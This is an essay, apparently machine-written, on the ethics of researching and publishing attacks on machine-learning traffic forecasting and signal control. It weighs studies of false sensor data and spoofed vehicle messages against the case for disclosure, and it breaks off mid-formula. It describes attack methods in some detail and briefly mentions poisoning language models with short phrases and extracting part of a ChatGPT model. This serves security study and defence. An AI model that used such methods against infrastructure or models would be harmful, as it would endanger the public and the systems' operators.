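# The ethics of attacking AI systems that run public infrastructure: research, disclosure and traffic control

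## How traffic systems use machine learning, and what it means to attack one

Traffic authorities use computers to time signals and predict congestion, and some of those computers now run machine-learning models, which are programs that learn from data instead of following rules an engineer wrote. The models act on readings from sensors, phones and vehicles, so anyone who can falsify the readings can influence the result. Researchers in computer security and transport engineering study this danger by building attacks, measuring the damage (usually in simulation) and publishing the method. People disagree about whether publication does more to help those who defend public infrastructure or those who would attack it. Some favour publishing everything, some favour withholding details, and some favour telling the system's operator first. Much of the dispute depends on what the models do, how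 many streets rely on them, and how much harm a false reading can cause.

### From a sensor reading to a green light

When a car stops at a red light, a loop of wire in the road surface may register its metal. A camera may also film it, and image-recognition software then counts the vehicles in the footage. The driver's phone may send its position and speed to a navigation company. A connected vehicle also broadcasts its own location, speed, acceleration and heading by radio, as Feng, Huang and colleagues (2022) explain in *On the Cybersecurity of Traffic Signal Control System With Connected Vehicles*. A roadside receiver picks up these messages for the signal controller, the computer in the cabinet beside the junction.

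The controller can use the reading immediately, for instance to keep a light green for a few more seconds. It can also log the reading. According to the US National Academies, high-resolution logs record signal changes and detector events up to ten times a second, and operators use them to find faults and poor timing before the public complains.

Forecasting traffic requires readings from more than one junction. A central computer averages these readings over a few minutes and feeds them to a forecasting model, which predicts speed or flow on many roads at once. During training, software compares the model's predictions with months of archived readings and adjusts the model to reduce the error. Once trained, the model might use the last hour of readings from several hundred sensors to predict traffic over the next hour. A route planner can then add up the predicted travel times along each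 possible route and suggest the quickest, and a signal system can lengthen the green light on an approach before a queue forms.

Traffic systems vary in how directly the forecast controls the lights. Inc. Russia, a business news site that cites the regional authority, describes a system in Tees Valley, in north-east England, that follows live traffic across 57 linked nodes and 196 signal sites, predicts congestion and changes the signal phases without an operator. The authority credits it with saving 5,000 hours of delay at six junctions in twelve months. In Utah, by contrast, USDOT, the US transport department, describes a predictive tool that recommends offsets (the lag between the greens at successive junctions). It helped raise the share of vehicles arriving on green along one corridor from 79 to 87 percent. The Canadian vendor Miovision (2026) sells software that searches for better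 timing plans, which engineers review before sending them to the controllers. A false reading therefore has to get past a person to affect the lights in Miovision's arrangement, but not in Tees Valley as Inc. Russia describes it.

### Fixed, adaptive and learned control

Under fixed-time control, traffic signals follow a plan that engineers drew up from past traffic counts, with different versions for different hours and days. The signals don't use live traffic data. Miovision, which has an interest in selling retiming, says the plans are usually revised every three to five years.

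Adaptive signal control, in the broad sense, is any signal timing that changes with measured or reported traffic. Engineers usually divide it into actuated control and adaptive control in the narrow sense, as *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* (Kwesiga, Guin and colleagues, 2026) does. Actuated control uses simple local rules that end a green when a gap opens in the traffic or when the green reaches its maximum length. Adaptive systems in the narrow sense, of which SCOOT and SCATS are the best known, recalculate the timing of a whole network from detector data and a model of traffic flow.

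A reinforcement-learning controller starts with no timing plan. In a simulated junction, software tries one signal phase after another and receives a reward when waiting falls. The controller that Saleh, Lazos and Abdel-Rahman (2026), in *A Minimally Informed Black-Box Fake-Report Attack on DRL Traffic-Signal Control*, chose as their victim is a fair specimen. Every ten seconds it receives sixteen numbers, the queue length and the first vehicle's waiting time in each of eight lanes, and selects one of eight phases. Its reward over an interval is

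(fall in waiting time ÷ 200 seconds) + (fall in queue length ÷ 40 vehicles),

so that cutting the waiting total by 20 seconds earns as much as cutting the queues by four vehicles. After many simulated hours the software settles on a policy, a fixed mapping from the sixteen numbers to a phase. The attacker's target is that mapping, or the numbers that go into it.

Older methods dominate on actual streets. Kwesiga and colleagues describe actuated control as the prevailing practice, and SCOOT and SCATS as widely deployed. The Center for Connected and Automated Transportation, a US research consortium, reports in *Research probes cyber risks in next-generation traffic signals* that many American junctions have moved from fixed plans to actuated control. Neither source gives a national share for each type. For a sense of scale, the traffic-data company INRIX reports in *See What Your Signals Data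 Can Tell You* that its 2026 scorecard drew on vehicle crossings at 276,880 American junctions.

Reinforcement learning has barely been used outside the laboratory. *Adaptive Traffic Signal Control based on Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) judged it largely untested on the complex, coordinated signals found in the field, and a year later Kwesiga and colleagues still listed several obstacles to deployment. It has, however, been tried on real streets. Traffic Technology Today reported in 2020 that an AI system was controlling three neighbouring junctions in Salford, in Greater Manchester, and in 2022 the supplier, VivaCity, described its work there as reinforcement learning. In Cambridge, the other trial city, the supplier's chief executive claimed journey times for motor traffic similar to those under a well-tuned conventional system, according to Connecting Cambridgeshire. These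 accounts are several years old and rely heavily on the supplier's claims, but they are hard to reconcile with the view of Raphael Stern, a civil engineer at the University of Minnesota, who told CCAT that deployment on real signals was still to come.

Beijing has begun a different kind of trial, with AI-equipped signals at 19 junctions and a fall of about 19% in a congestion index, according to a June report by People's Daily Online, *北京の交差点19ヶ所にAI搭載の信号機投入 渋滞指数が約19％下降* (2026). In July, the local news site Qianlong described the city's first use of a large AI model to adjust signal timing from video, at 13 junctions, in *北京红绿灯用上AI大模型！试点区域通行体验明显改善* (2026). A large AI model need not involve reinforcement learning, so a weakness in one kind of controller can't be assumed to exist in the other. The city's AI signal control was still a pilot in October, according to People's Daily's *人工智能让红绿灯更聪明*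 (2026).

The ethical questions about attacking a reinforcement-learning controller mostly concern equipment that cities may buy later, while those about attacking detector data concern equipment that cities already have.

### What counts as an attack

False-data injection means feeding a system invented or altered readings. In *Cybersecurity of next-generation traffic signal control with CAVs*, Stern and Kiani (2026) write the reading the controller receives as s′ = s + α, where s is the true reading and α is the amount the attacker has added.

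Suppose a simple controller gives the next green to the longest queue. Four cars are waiting on the north approach and twelve on the east, so the east should get the green. An attacker adds ten phantom cars to the data for the north approach. The controller now receives counts of 14 and 12, and gives the green to the north. If this delays the east's green by ten seconds, twelve drivers lose ten seconds each and four drivers gain ten seconds each, for a net loss of 80 vehicle-seconds. The attacker did not need to break into the controller, which worked as designed on false data.

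An adversarial perturbation is a bounded change to a model's input, chosen to make the output wrong. The attacker looks for the change δ that does the most damage while no single entry of δ exceeds a limit ε, which represents how much the attacker can change without being detected or exceeding their means. At the imaginary junction, adding nine phantom cars to the north's count is enough (13 against 12). If the limit is five, no false report from the north will work at that moment, and the attacker has to wait until the two counts are closer.

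False-data injection refers to how false data enters a system, while adversarial perturbation refers to how the attacker chose the changes, so an attack can be both or only one. Stern and Kiani inject false data without optimising it, drawing the added amount at random around a chosen average. A researcher who alters archived speeds in a file on her own computer crafts a perturbation but injects nothing into any system. Her attack is realizable only if someone could make the same changes in the physical world. Saleh and colleagues impose that condition by letting their attacker add phantom vehicles to her own approach but not erase real ones or edit the reports from other approaches. Attackers may also corrupt a model's training data, which NIST (2025), the US standards institute, calls poisoning.

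Researchers also make different assumptions about how much the attacker knows, usually labelled white-box, grey-box and black-box. A white-box attacker at the imaginary junction knows the longest-queue rule and every count, so she reports exactly nine extra cars. A grey-box attacker might know the rule but not the count on the east. A black-box attacker can only observe or query the system. She watches the lights and may work out the rule from the patterns she sees, or else she reports as many cars as she dares.

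For a forecasting model, complete knowledge includes the speed that drivers will actually reach half an hour later. The attacker needs this to push the forecast as far as possible from the truth. A researcher can look it up in archived data, but someone attacking a live system can't know it in advance.

White-box studies are still useful. NIST treats them as a test against the worst case, though it regards black-box attacks as the most practical kind. It is more realistic to assume full knowledge for some systems than for others. Feng and colleagues point out that connected vehicles and signals broadcast their messages, so an attacker within range could collect all of the control system's inputs and outputs. Saleh and colleagues assume that a roadside attacker can see only her own approach and the current signal phase. A black-box attack is not necessarily easy to carry out, either. Their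 attacker needs little knowledge, but she must have a working credential or transmitter through which the junction accepts her reports.

### What researchers attack, and what kind of weakness they find

The word "attack" covers very different kinds of experiments. In the least intrusive kind, a researcher takes a model trained on archived data, alters some of the recorded inputs and measures how much the forecast changes. This doesn't affect any traffic signals, and the resulting forecasting error may or may not cause a traffic jam in a live system.

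Researchers can measure delay at a simulated junction. Stern and Kiani simulated four junctions in Hennepin County, Minnesota, using the county's own traffic patterns, and Saleh and colleagues simulated a junction modelled on one in Cologne. Real traffic data make such work more credible, but it is still not a field test. *Sim2Signal* (Al Rafi, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) lists ways in which the street differs from simulation: noisy or broken sensors, delays before a requested phase takes effect, unfamiliar driving, and objectives that the training reward left out. Each of these worsened the controllers' performance when it was introduced, and delays in changing phase did the most harm. On the benchmark's American networks, some of the ordinary rules about which phase may follow which excluded roughly 43% of the switches that a simulator would allow. Even this benchmark used a second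 simulated environment in place of the real world. An attack might therefore do more or less damage on the street than in simulation, and simulation alone cannot show which.

In a bench method called hardware-in-the-loop testing, a commercial signal controller runs its own timing program while a computer simulates the traffic. Feng and colleagues built a larger version at Mcity, a closed test site for connected and automated vehicles in Michigan, with virtual traffic and a real radio network. Such a test can show that a message gets through and that a device acts on it, without delaying the public.

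The last kind of target is a live system, with actual drivers and pedestrians. It is the only target where the research itself puts strangers at risk. It is also the only one where the result covers the sensors, the network, the operator's settings and the staff who might notice a problem, all working together.

The kind of weakness matters as much as the kind of target because it determines who can repair it. Some weaknesses are specific to one product. For example, Feng and colleagues cite an administrator-account flaw in an on-board unit, the radio computer in a connected vehicle. The flaw exposed the certificates used to authenticate the unit's messages. Such a flaw affects particular versions of a product, and the manufacturer can, at least in principle, fix it with a software update.

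When a class of models shares a weakness, there is no single party to report it to. Small, carefully chosen changes to the input mislead neural networks of many designs, and NIST notes that an attacker can craft a change on one model and use it against another. Adversarial training, which means training a model on attacked inputs, is among the more promising remedies, but it can reduce accuracy. A city that adopted it might get a model that resists attacks better but performs slightly worse when it isn't under attack.

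The third weakness is in the reporting channel. If a junction accepts counts or vehicle messages without checking them against other data, a better model may not help much. Saleh and colleagues observe that encryption does not solve the problem either when the attacker holds valid credentials. The weakness also predates machine learning. Feng and colleagues cite earlier work in which false detector data misled actuated controllers, which contain no trained model. The remedy is to compare sources. Stern suggested to CCAT that neighbouring junctions could share their counts, so that any count that did not fit the others would stand out, though his team's simulation did not include this.

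A paper can involve more than one of these weaknesses, and its title may name the wrong one. For example, an attack described as targeting a learned controller is sometimes an attack on the channel that supplies its data.

### The harms, and what limits them

Researchers usually measure the harm from an attack as delay, using waiting time or the number of stopped vehicles. Delay can be the attacker's aim or a by-product. Feng and colleagues distinguish attackers who want a quicker journey or an escape from the police from those who want to clog the network. They expect the first kind of attack to be local and brief, but think the second could last much longer because the attacker doesn't need to be on the road. Stern raised with CCAT the possibility that attackers could disable a city's signals to extort the city.

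Delays can also be dangerous. A queue that holds up commuters also holds up any ambulance caught in it, and a few minutes matter more to the patient than to the commuters. Average waiting times don't show this difference. Loss of trust is even harder to measure. Drivers who think a light has failed may start to ignore it, and an operator who no longer trusts the data may switch off a system that was saving time. It is very uncertain how likely any of these harms are. In 2022, Feng and colleagues knew of no real attack on signals that rely on connected vehicles, and they attributed this largely to the systems still being in development.

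Engineers have built the strongest protection against the most alarming possibility, green lights for crossing streams of traffic. A signal cabinet contains a malfunction monitoring unit, built in hardware or firmware (a device's low-level software). It checks the signal outputs separately from the program that decides the timing. If conflicting greens appear, it overrides the controller and sets the lights flashing. Feng and colleagues conclude that an attacker who can only falsify data would find it difficult to produce an unsafe combination of lights.

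The timing software sets further limits. The controller that Saleh and colleagues attack can choose only among phases without conflicts, and Kwesiga and colleagues block any choice that would break the rules on minimum green and clearance time. False data can make such a controller choose badly, but only among safe options.

None of this protects against delay, because the monitoring unit cannot detect whether the green went to the longer queue. Stern and Kiani argue that delay could also lead indirectly to crashes, because drivers stuck in slow traffic grow irritable and unpredictable. That is plausible, but their simulation counted stopped vehicles, not collisions. They also note that engineers can calculate bounds on how much a traditional actuated controller's performance degrades when its data are bad, but that reinforcement-learning controllers come with no such guarantee.

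An operator who suspects the data can always go back to a fixed plan, which false readings cannot affect. Stern called fixed-time signals "bulletproof" in his interview with CCAT. This is a little too strong, since an intruder who gains access to the controller can rewrite the plan, although most controllers are on private wired networks that are harder to enter. The city also loses the responsiveness for which it bought the adaptive system until the doubt about the data is resolved.

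## What attack studies on traffic systems have shown

Operators deciding whether to trust a forecast or a detector would want to know how much damage false data can do. Researchers have published estimates for forecasting models and signal controllers. Most of these estimates are large, and some are easy to misread.

### Making a forecast wrong

In *Practical Adversarial Attacks on Spatiotemporal Traffic Forecasting Models*, Liu, Liu and Jiang (2022) attacked GraphWaveNet, then among the most accurate traffic forecasting models. GraphWaveNet treats road sensors as points in a network and uses the readings at each point to help forecast traffic at its neighbours, since a jam at one sensor often reaches the next a few minutes later. In this experiment, it used the last hour of five-minute readings to forecast the next hour at every sensor.

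The attacker wants the forecast to be as wrong as possible without touching too many sensors or changing any of them too much. In simplified form, she looks for the change δ that will

maximise L(f(x + δ), y)

subject to: δ alters no more than η sensors, and no single reading by more than ε.

Here x is the last hour of readings, f is the trained model, y is the traffic that follows, and L measures the gap between the forecast and y.

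Nobody attacking a live system can know y, the actual future speed, in advance. If the model forecasts 50 mph on a road where drivers will do 45, raising the forecast makes it less accurate, while lowering it slightly makes it more accurate. The reverse is true if drivers will do 55. An attacker who doesn't know whether the forecast is already too high or too low can't tell which way to push it.

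Liu and colleagues get around this by replacing y with the trained model's own forecast from the available readings, plus a little random noise. The attack then pushes the forecast away from what it would otherwise have been, and the noise varies the direction of the push. If the model is normally accurate, this is roughly the same as pushing the forecast away from the truth. In the example, the forecast of 50 mph is off by 5 mph before the attack. Moving it to 70 puts it off by 25 mph, and moving it to 30 puts it off by 15 mph. Even a push toward the true value increases the error if it is more than twice the model's ordinary error. The attacker may also lack the latest readings, so the method estimates them from earlier ones.

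The method then ranks the sensors by how strongly a change in each would affect the error, and selects the top tenth. It adjusts those sensors' readings in small steps, each of which increases the estimated error, and stops at the limit ε.

Liu and colleagues tried this on two datasets that researchers often use to compare forecasting models. One has readings from 325 sensors in the San Francisco Bay Area between January and May 2017, and the other from 207 sensors in Los Angeles County between March and June 2012. They trained the model on the first 70% of each dataset and attacked it on the last 20%, altering the readings from a tenth of the sensors (about 32 in the Bay Area and 20 in Los Angeles). They attacked their own copy of a model, running on old data, so the attack could not have affected any road. The Bay Area readings originally came from the measurement system of Caltrans, California's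 transport department, but the paper mentions no other role for Caltrans. The team put its code online.

In the Bay Area, the mean error rose from 1.975 to 6.133, presumably in miles per hour, the usual unit of these archives. In Los Angeles, it rose from 6.350 to about 7.9 under the stronger of two versions of the attack. The Los Angeles forecast was less accurate before the attack than the Bay Area forecast was during it, so it had less accuracy to lose, which may partly explain the smaller increase.

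Three other forecasting models also did badly on the Bay Area data. One model's error somewhat more than doubled, and another's rose more than sevenfold, from 2.15 to 16.0. The weakness isn't limited to GraphWaveNet, though its severity varies widely between models.

The damage also spread beyond the altered sensors. In one example from the morning peak, Liu and colleagues report that accuracy fell by 60.4% at the altered sensors and by up to about 47% at their neighbours. This happens because the models use one sensor's reading to forecast traffic at the next, which makes them accurate but also spreads false readings.

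They prove an upper limit on this effect. If the model has K layers, then

(change in the model's output)² ≤ (λβC)^(2K) × ε² × η,

where λ bounds the model's weights, β describes how sharply each layer can respond to its input, and C is the largest number of neighbours that any sensor has. Doubling the number of altered sensors doubles the limit, and doubling the permitted change to each reading quadruples it. The limit can be very loose, however. With λβC equal to 2 and eight layers, the first factor alone is 65,536. An operator could learn from the formula which quantities are worth restricting, but not how wrong a forecast is likely to be.

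### What "67.8% degradation" means

The abstract of the paper describes the Bay Area result as a performance degradation of up to 67.8%. Most readers would take this to mean that the error rose by 67.8%, from 1.975 to about 3.3, when in fact it rose to 6.133. Liu and colleagues divided the increase by the error under attack:

(6.133 − 1.975) ÷ 6.133 = 67.8%.

The usual method is to divide the increase in error by the original error, which gives about 211%, meaning the error slightly more than tripled. On the paper's measure, an error ten times the original would count as 90% degradation, and no attack could reach 100%. The two measures differ little for Los Angeles (20% on the paper's measure and 25% on the usual one) because the error there changed much less.

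The headline figure therefore understates the effect on the forecast. The effect on drivers is harder to estimate. A ten-mile drive takes 10 minutes at 60 mph and about 11 minutes at 54 mph, so a six-mph error would hardly matter on a clear road. At 20 mph the same drive takes 30 minutes, and at 14 mph it takes almost 43, so the same error in heavy traffic could easily send a driver on the wrong route. Liu and colleagues measured only the error in forecast speeds and did not simulate how drivers or signals would respond to the forecasts.

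### How practical the attack is

The word "practical" in the paper's title is fair because the attacker alters a tenth of the sensors rather than all of them and doesn't need to know the future. Other parts of the set-up are more demanding.

The largest problem is the size of the permitted change. Liu and colleagues scaled all speeds to run from 0 to 1 and set ε, the maximum change, at 0.5, which is half the range. If the range were 0 to 70 mph, a sensor on a road moving at 60 could report 25. They nevertheless describe the limit as keeping the changes imperceptible to humans. That idea comes from image recognition, where an altered photograph can look the same as the original, and it has no obvious equivalent for a table of traffic speeds. A better test would be whether a fault-checking program, or an engineer looking at a map of the network, would notice the change.

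A crash can make a reading fall suddenly from 60 to 25, so one such change is plausible. Thirty-two across a region, without matching queues at the sensors in between, would be much less so. The paper doesn't test whether a simple plausibility check would catch the attack. It reports that the error rose and then fell slightly as the limit increased from 0 to 90% of the range. An operator would probably care most about low limits, where false readings are hardest to tell from ordinary noise, but the main results all use 0.5.

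The attacker also needs a lot of information. The main results assume what the paper calls a grey-box attacker, who has the trained model and the readings from the whole network and lacks only the true outcome. In a black-box version, the attacker built the attack on a different forecasting model and applied it to GraphWaveNet. The error still more than doubled, from 1.977 to 4.564. This version is closer to what an outsider could attempt, although she would need either data similar to the target's training data or the ability to query the target.

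It is also unclear how the attacker would reach the sensors. The selected tenth can change from one moment to the next, so she might need access to many more than 32 sensors. If she had broken into the central computer, she could alter any reading, and would keep to a tenth more out of caution than for lack of access. If she were tampering with roadside equipment, she would be limited to the sensors she could reach. This might not weaken the attack much, since controlling some sensors seems to have mattered much more than knowing which ones to choose. When Liu and colleagues chose the sensors at random and kept the rest of their method, the Bay Area error still reached 5.902, against 6.133 with the calculated choice. In Los Angeles, a standard attack on random sensors reached 7.895, almost as high as the best result.

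We therefore read the study as good evidence that forecasting models of that generation had no built-in resistance to false readings, but as weak evidence that anyone could exploit this weakness unnoticed. Liu and colleagues also report that adversarial training removed most of the added error.

An attacker would face much the same problem outside transport. An electricity company, for example, forecasts demand from recent consumption and the weather. If an attacker could falsify the temperature readings, x would be those readings and y the demand that followed, and she would again have to guess y in advance. A company that underestimates demand has to find extra power at short notice, whereas a bad traffic forecast mostly delays drivers. A threefold error on Bay Area roads is very weak evidence of how large the error in a demand forecast would be.

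### One vehicle against a signal system

Researchers who study attacks on signal control can measure delay directly. The attacks vary in how much they require of the attacker. Of the seven earlier attacks that Saleh and colleagues classified, only four used messages that someone could physically inject.

*Exposing Congestion Attack on Emerging Connected Vehicle based Traffic Signal Control* (Chen, Yin and colleagues, 2018) is the oldest study considered here and the closest to a real installation. It examined the Intelligent Traffic Signal System (I-SIG), which the US transport department sponsored. I-SIG is adaptive signal control in the broad sense, but it contains no trained model. It uses the positions and speeds that connected vehicles broadcast to estimate when each will arrive, then calculates the sequence of green lights with the least total delay. In field tests in Anthem, Arizona,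 and Palo Alto, California, it had reduced delay by 26.6%.

The attacker in this study controls one vehicle, which may be parked near the junction. Its messages carry a valid certificate, so the system accepts them, but they give a false position and speed. Chen and colleagues generated 873 snapshots of simulated traffic and tried every false message of this kind on each. With I-SIG's default settings, the attack increased delay in 99.9% of the snapshots, and total delay rose by as much as 68.1%.

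The researchers conclude that an attack could make delay 23.4% higher than if the city had never installed I-SIG. If delay without the system is 100, the system reduces it to 73.4, and the attack then raises it by 68.1%, to 123.4. But the saving comes from field tests and the increase from simulated snapshots, in which the delay was itself an estimate. The 23.4% is best taken as a rough indication that the attack could more than cancel the benefit.

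Chen and colleagues found that a design compromise allowed one vehicle among more than a hundred to have so much influence. The roadside computer has only a few seconds to calculate a plan, so by default the software plans two stages ahead, which gives each movement a single green. Every expected vehicle has to fit into that green, and a false vehicle due to arrive very late can hold it open while everyone else waits. When the software plans further ahead, it can leave the late vehicle for the next green.

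A faster computer would allow this, but I-SIG has another weakness. Many vehicles don't broadcast anything. While fewer than 95% do, I-SIG estimates where the others are from the positions of those it can detect, and one false report can make it infer a long queue that doesn't exist.

Chen and colleagues then tested both weaknesses in a more realistic simulation. They used the map and signal settings of a real junction, filmed its traffic for an hour and counted the vehicles by hand. The simulated attack ran continuously for an hour, and the team repeated each run three times. The table gives the average increase in total delay.

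| Share of vehicles that broadcast | Planning two stages ahead (default) | Planning five stages ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 66.7% | 4.8% |
| 75% | 61.7% | 181.6% |
| 50% | 64.2% | 193.3% |
| 25% | 46.2% | 133.2% |

Planning further ahead almost eliminates the problem once every vehicle broadcasts, but until then it performed worse than the default under the attacks the team tried. The comparison isn't exact, because the team used a different attack for each setting and did not run the false-queue attack against the default. Still, they cite an estimate that it will take 25 to 30 years for 95% of vehicles to broadcast, so most of the table's lower rows describe conditions that a city would face for a long time.

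The largest increases in delay came from queues in the left-turn lanes, which grew until they blocked the lanes beside them. In one run, the blocking began after about 19 minutes and recurred until the end of the hour. Of the nearly 600 vehicles that arrived in that time, about half took almost three minutes to make a trip that normally takes half a minute, and 22% took more than seven minutes. An average increase in delay doesn't show that a slow junction can become one where traffic hardly moves.

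Chen and colleagues ran the latest released version of I-SIG's code, which the transport department had made freely available, and noted that the system was being deployed in Tampa. The team's question-and-answer page, *Congestion Attack on CV-based Traffic Signal Control*, also lists New York City. The team writes there that budget and ethical concerns ruled out a test with hundreds of real vehicles, so all the evidence comes from simulation.

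Neither the paper's description of its method nor the web page mentions an operator taking part in the work. The designers' side had some representation, because Yiheng Feng, who co-wrote the paper, had also co-written the 2015 article on which I-SIG's control method was based. Feng's involvement probably improved the analysis, but it was no substitute for asking a city's signal engineers what they would notice and how they would respond.

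### Newer attacks on adaptive and learned controllers

Later studies have mostly replaced hand-built attacks with software that learns how to attack. Irfan, Rahman and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning based Cyberattack Model for Adaptive Traffic Signal Controller*, trained an attacking program against a simulated controller that used a fixed rule to allocate green time according to how long vehicles had waited. The program could add at most two fake vehicles at a time. It was rewarded for increasing the total waiting time and penalized slightly for more ambitious actions, to represent the effort they would take.

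This study also points to a possible flaw in simulated attacks generally. A fake vehicle is only a radio message, so a real car could drive through its reported position, but a simulator may treat it as a solid object that gets in the way of real traffic. Irfan and colleagues criticise an earlier attack for not preventing this, and added a procedure that removes the fake vehicles. Without such a procedure, some of the delay reported in a simulation may come from fake vehicles blocking the road, which could not happen on a real street. We don't know how much this affects published results. The system that Irfan and colleagues attacked existed only in simulation, on a road layout built for the purpose, and their account of the experiment includes no operator.

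In *Learning Adversarial Attacks on Adaptive Traffic Signal Control Systems Under Cooperative Perception*, Li, Zhu and Feng (2025) of Purdue University attacked a signal controller that learns. They considered junctions where connected vehicles report their own positions and any other vehicles their sensors detect. This helps the controller count cars that don't broadcast, but it also lets an attacker use one invented vehicle to report many others. In their experiments, the attack raised the average delay by 62.5%.

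Li and colleagues call the attack black-box because it does not require knowledge of the controller's internal workings. But according to their poster, the attacking program receives the same information as the controller: the number of vehicles on each stretch of road, their speeds, the current signal phase and how long it has lasted. An attacker at the roadside would have to collect all of this. The attacking program's reward combines the delay it causes with the number of fake vehicles it uses, so the 62.5% figure also depends on how heavily the researchers chose to penalise fake vehicles. They presented the study as work in progress. They tested the attack on a research model of a controller and mention no operator in their summary.

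Stern and Kiani at the University of Minnesota attacked learned controllers much more crudely, using the random additions to vehicle counts described earlier. They tested average additions of one to five vehicles, ran ten simulations at each level, and compared the results with those of a conventional fixed plan over 45 minutes of traffic.

Outside the rush hour, the learned controllers left fewer vehicles waiting than the fixed plan did when the data had not been falsified. Their advantage shrank as the attack grew stronger, and eventually they did worse than the fixed plan. In the rush hour, demand was too high for any of the controllers to keep up. The learned ones still generally did better than the fixed plan with accurate data, and their performance worsened under attack. Stern and Kiani present only graphs, without percentages, so the results can't be compared precisely with the Purdue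 figure.

The controllers also had little training, only ten simulated episodes of 200 steps each. A city would presumably want much more before deploying one, and it is hard to guess whether a better-trained controller would withstand attacks better or simply rely more heavily on its data. Stern and Kiani call connectivity and automation "still somewhat speculative technologies" and say that the results of such work are only as valid as the assumptions behind them.

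This is the only one of the five studies that describes a road authority providing data. Liu and colleagues used existing archives. Hennepin County supplied the traffic patterns, and the US transport department paid for the research. Supplying data is a limited role, and the report does not describe county engineers reviewing the attack or trying to detect it. A graduate student funded by the project later took what they had learned to an internship at a county public works department, which may be a more useful form of contact than it sounds.

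### Comparing the figures

The figures of 67.8%, 68.1% and 62.5% are similar only by coincidence. Liu and colleagues measured the increase in forecast error and divided it by the error under attack. The I-SIG and Purdue figures are increases in delay, which the I-SIG team, and apparently the Purdue team, divided by the delay before the attack. On Liu and colleagues' measure, the I-SIG figure would be about 41% and the Purdue figure about 38%. The attacks also differ in size, from one vehicle sending false data to a tenth of a region's sensors. Averaging these results, or treating them as repeated confirmations of one effect, would be a mistake.

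None of the five studies reports an attack on a deployed system. The I-SIG team came closest by using the released code of a system that cities were installing, but it ran that code in a simulator. The team cites a 2014 analysis of traffic equipment in use, which found weak credentials and signals that could be controlled remotely. Those flaws were in access to the equipment and involved no trained model.

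## The case for publishing attacks

Liu and colleagues put the code for their attack on forecasting models online, where an attacker can download it as easily as a traffic engineer can. Researchers who defend this openness argue that secrecy about a design does not protect it for long, and that capable attackers will find a weakness whether or not anyone publishes it. They also argue that defenders have less time than attackers and need working attacks to test against, because nobody knows whether a system is robust until someone has tried hard to break it. Some add that agencies act on public evidence after ignoring private warnings. The evidence for these claims is uneven, and nearly all of it comes from outside transport.

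### Secrecy about the design

The argument against secrecy goes back to military codes. In *La cryptographie militaire* (1883), Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch linguist who taught in Paris, listed six requirements for a cipher that an army could use for years. The second was that the system must not require secrecy and could fall into enemy hands without harm. By the system he meant the tables, code books and machines, which many people have to carry and the enemy might capture in any engagement. The key, a word or number that two correspondents agree on and can change, would stay secret. He urged the French war ministry to give up secret methods and accept only a system that military schools could teach openly and neighbouring countries could copy.

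In 1949, the American mathematician Claude Shannon built the same idea into a mathematical theory in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems*. He assumed that "the enemy knows the system being used" and called this assumption "pessimistic and hence safe". He also thought it was realistic in the long run, because an enemy would probably work out the system eventually.

This is advice about what a designer should assume, and it doesn't follow that anyone should tell the enemy. Shannon's own material first appeared in a confidential report in 1946.

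The comparison with ciphers is also imperfect, because a cipher with a public design still has a secret key. Shannon notes that a system with only one possible key has no secrecy, since the enemy knows as much as the intended reader. A signal controller that gives the next green to the longest queue is in much the same position, because anyone who knows the rule and the counts can predict the lights. The closest equivalent to a key is the credential that makes a junction accept a vehicle's messages, and the attacker in the I-SIG study had a valid one. If obscurity was protecting such a junction, publication leaves it with little protection.

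It is hard to know how often obscurity protects a system, because the secrets people hear about are the ones that failed. The blog Financial Cryptography (2004) objected to the usual reverence for Kerckhoffs's second requirement, arguing that plenty of systems do "deliver security through obscurity". The requirement is a good reason for a city to turn down a vendor whose only assurance is that nobody knows how the product works, but a weaker reason to publish an attack on a product the city already runs.

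### Whether attackers would find the weakness anyway

*Hidden State Poisoning Attacks against Mamba-based Language Models* (Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester, 2026) makes a recent version of this argument. The researchers found short phrases that cause some language models to lose track of earlier text. They write that withholding such findings would leave practitioners unaware of threats that "determined adversaries could independently discover". Their ethics statement gives no evidence of how often adversaries make such discoveries.

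In *Why I attack* (2024), Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher now at the AI company Anthropic, describes finding a way to copy part of a language model behind OpenAI's ChatGPT for a few hundred dollars. He told OpenAI, which changed its system, and then he published the attack. A week later, someone else who had found the same attack independently published it too.

This is a real example of rediscovery, but it involves two people who publish their findings, so it is weak evidence about criminals. Carlini also describes the weakness as a fairly simple consequence of linear algebra and how language models work. Other researchers are more likely to find a flaw like that than one that depends on the quirks of a particular city's signals.

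An earlier case suggests that Carlini doesn't always expect others to find the same flaws he does. As a first-year student at Berkeley, he found a flaw in the enrolment system that would have let him withdraw other students from the university, and he kept quiet about it for four years. Waiting would have been a poor way to protect anyone if he had been confident that a malicious person would soon find it too.

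There is also some tension between the claim that criminals would find these attacks anyway and the claim that attack researchers do something valuable that others don't. Carlini says he has co-authored more attacks on defences against adversarial perturbations than the rest of the research community combined. If the work depends so heavily on a few people, it is not obvious that criminals would have done it without them. One possible reply is that a criminal needs only one weakness in one system, and has a stronger incentive to find it than a researcher testing a whole class of models.

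AI may be making rediscovery more likely. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, reported that Anthropic initially gave only selected partners working on security access to its Claude Mythos model. He also quoted an open-source maintainer who was spending hours a day on security reports, many of them very good. Those reports concern ordinary software, but if attacks on trained models become as easy to find, withholding one for four years will be much riskier than it was when Carlini was a student.

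### What defenders learn from a worked attack

A city's engineers have to keep every junction running and watch for every kind of false reading, while an attacker can spend months on one junction and one method. Publishing a worked attack saves the engineers some of that time, since they can test their systems against it without inventing it themselves.

Kerckhoffs similarly argued that army officers would keep making blunders that exposed their keys until they learned codebreaking themselves. His article included a new method for breaking ciphers in common use. He also described a secret dispatch that reached the war ministry on a Sunday, when the man who could decode it was away. A staff officer deciphered it without the key in a few hours.

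The best modern evidence comes from Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020). *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* tested thirteen defences against adversarial perturbations, most of them for image recognition, from three leading machine-learning conferences. Nearly all the designers had tested their defences with adaptive attacks, attacks built to defeat a particular defence. Tramèr and colleagues still reduced the accuracy of all thirteen well below what the designers had claimed.

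One case shows how a careful test can miss a weakness. In this defence, a classifier first labels an image, for example as a dog. A separate dog detector then scores how much the image looks like a dog, and the system rejects the image if the score is too low. To pass off a cat as a dog, an attacker has to fool both the classifier and the dog detector. The designers' own attack fooled the classifier and then tried to maximise

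the highest h_i(x′) among all classes i except the true one,

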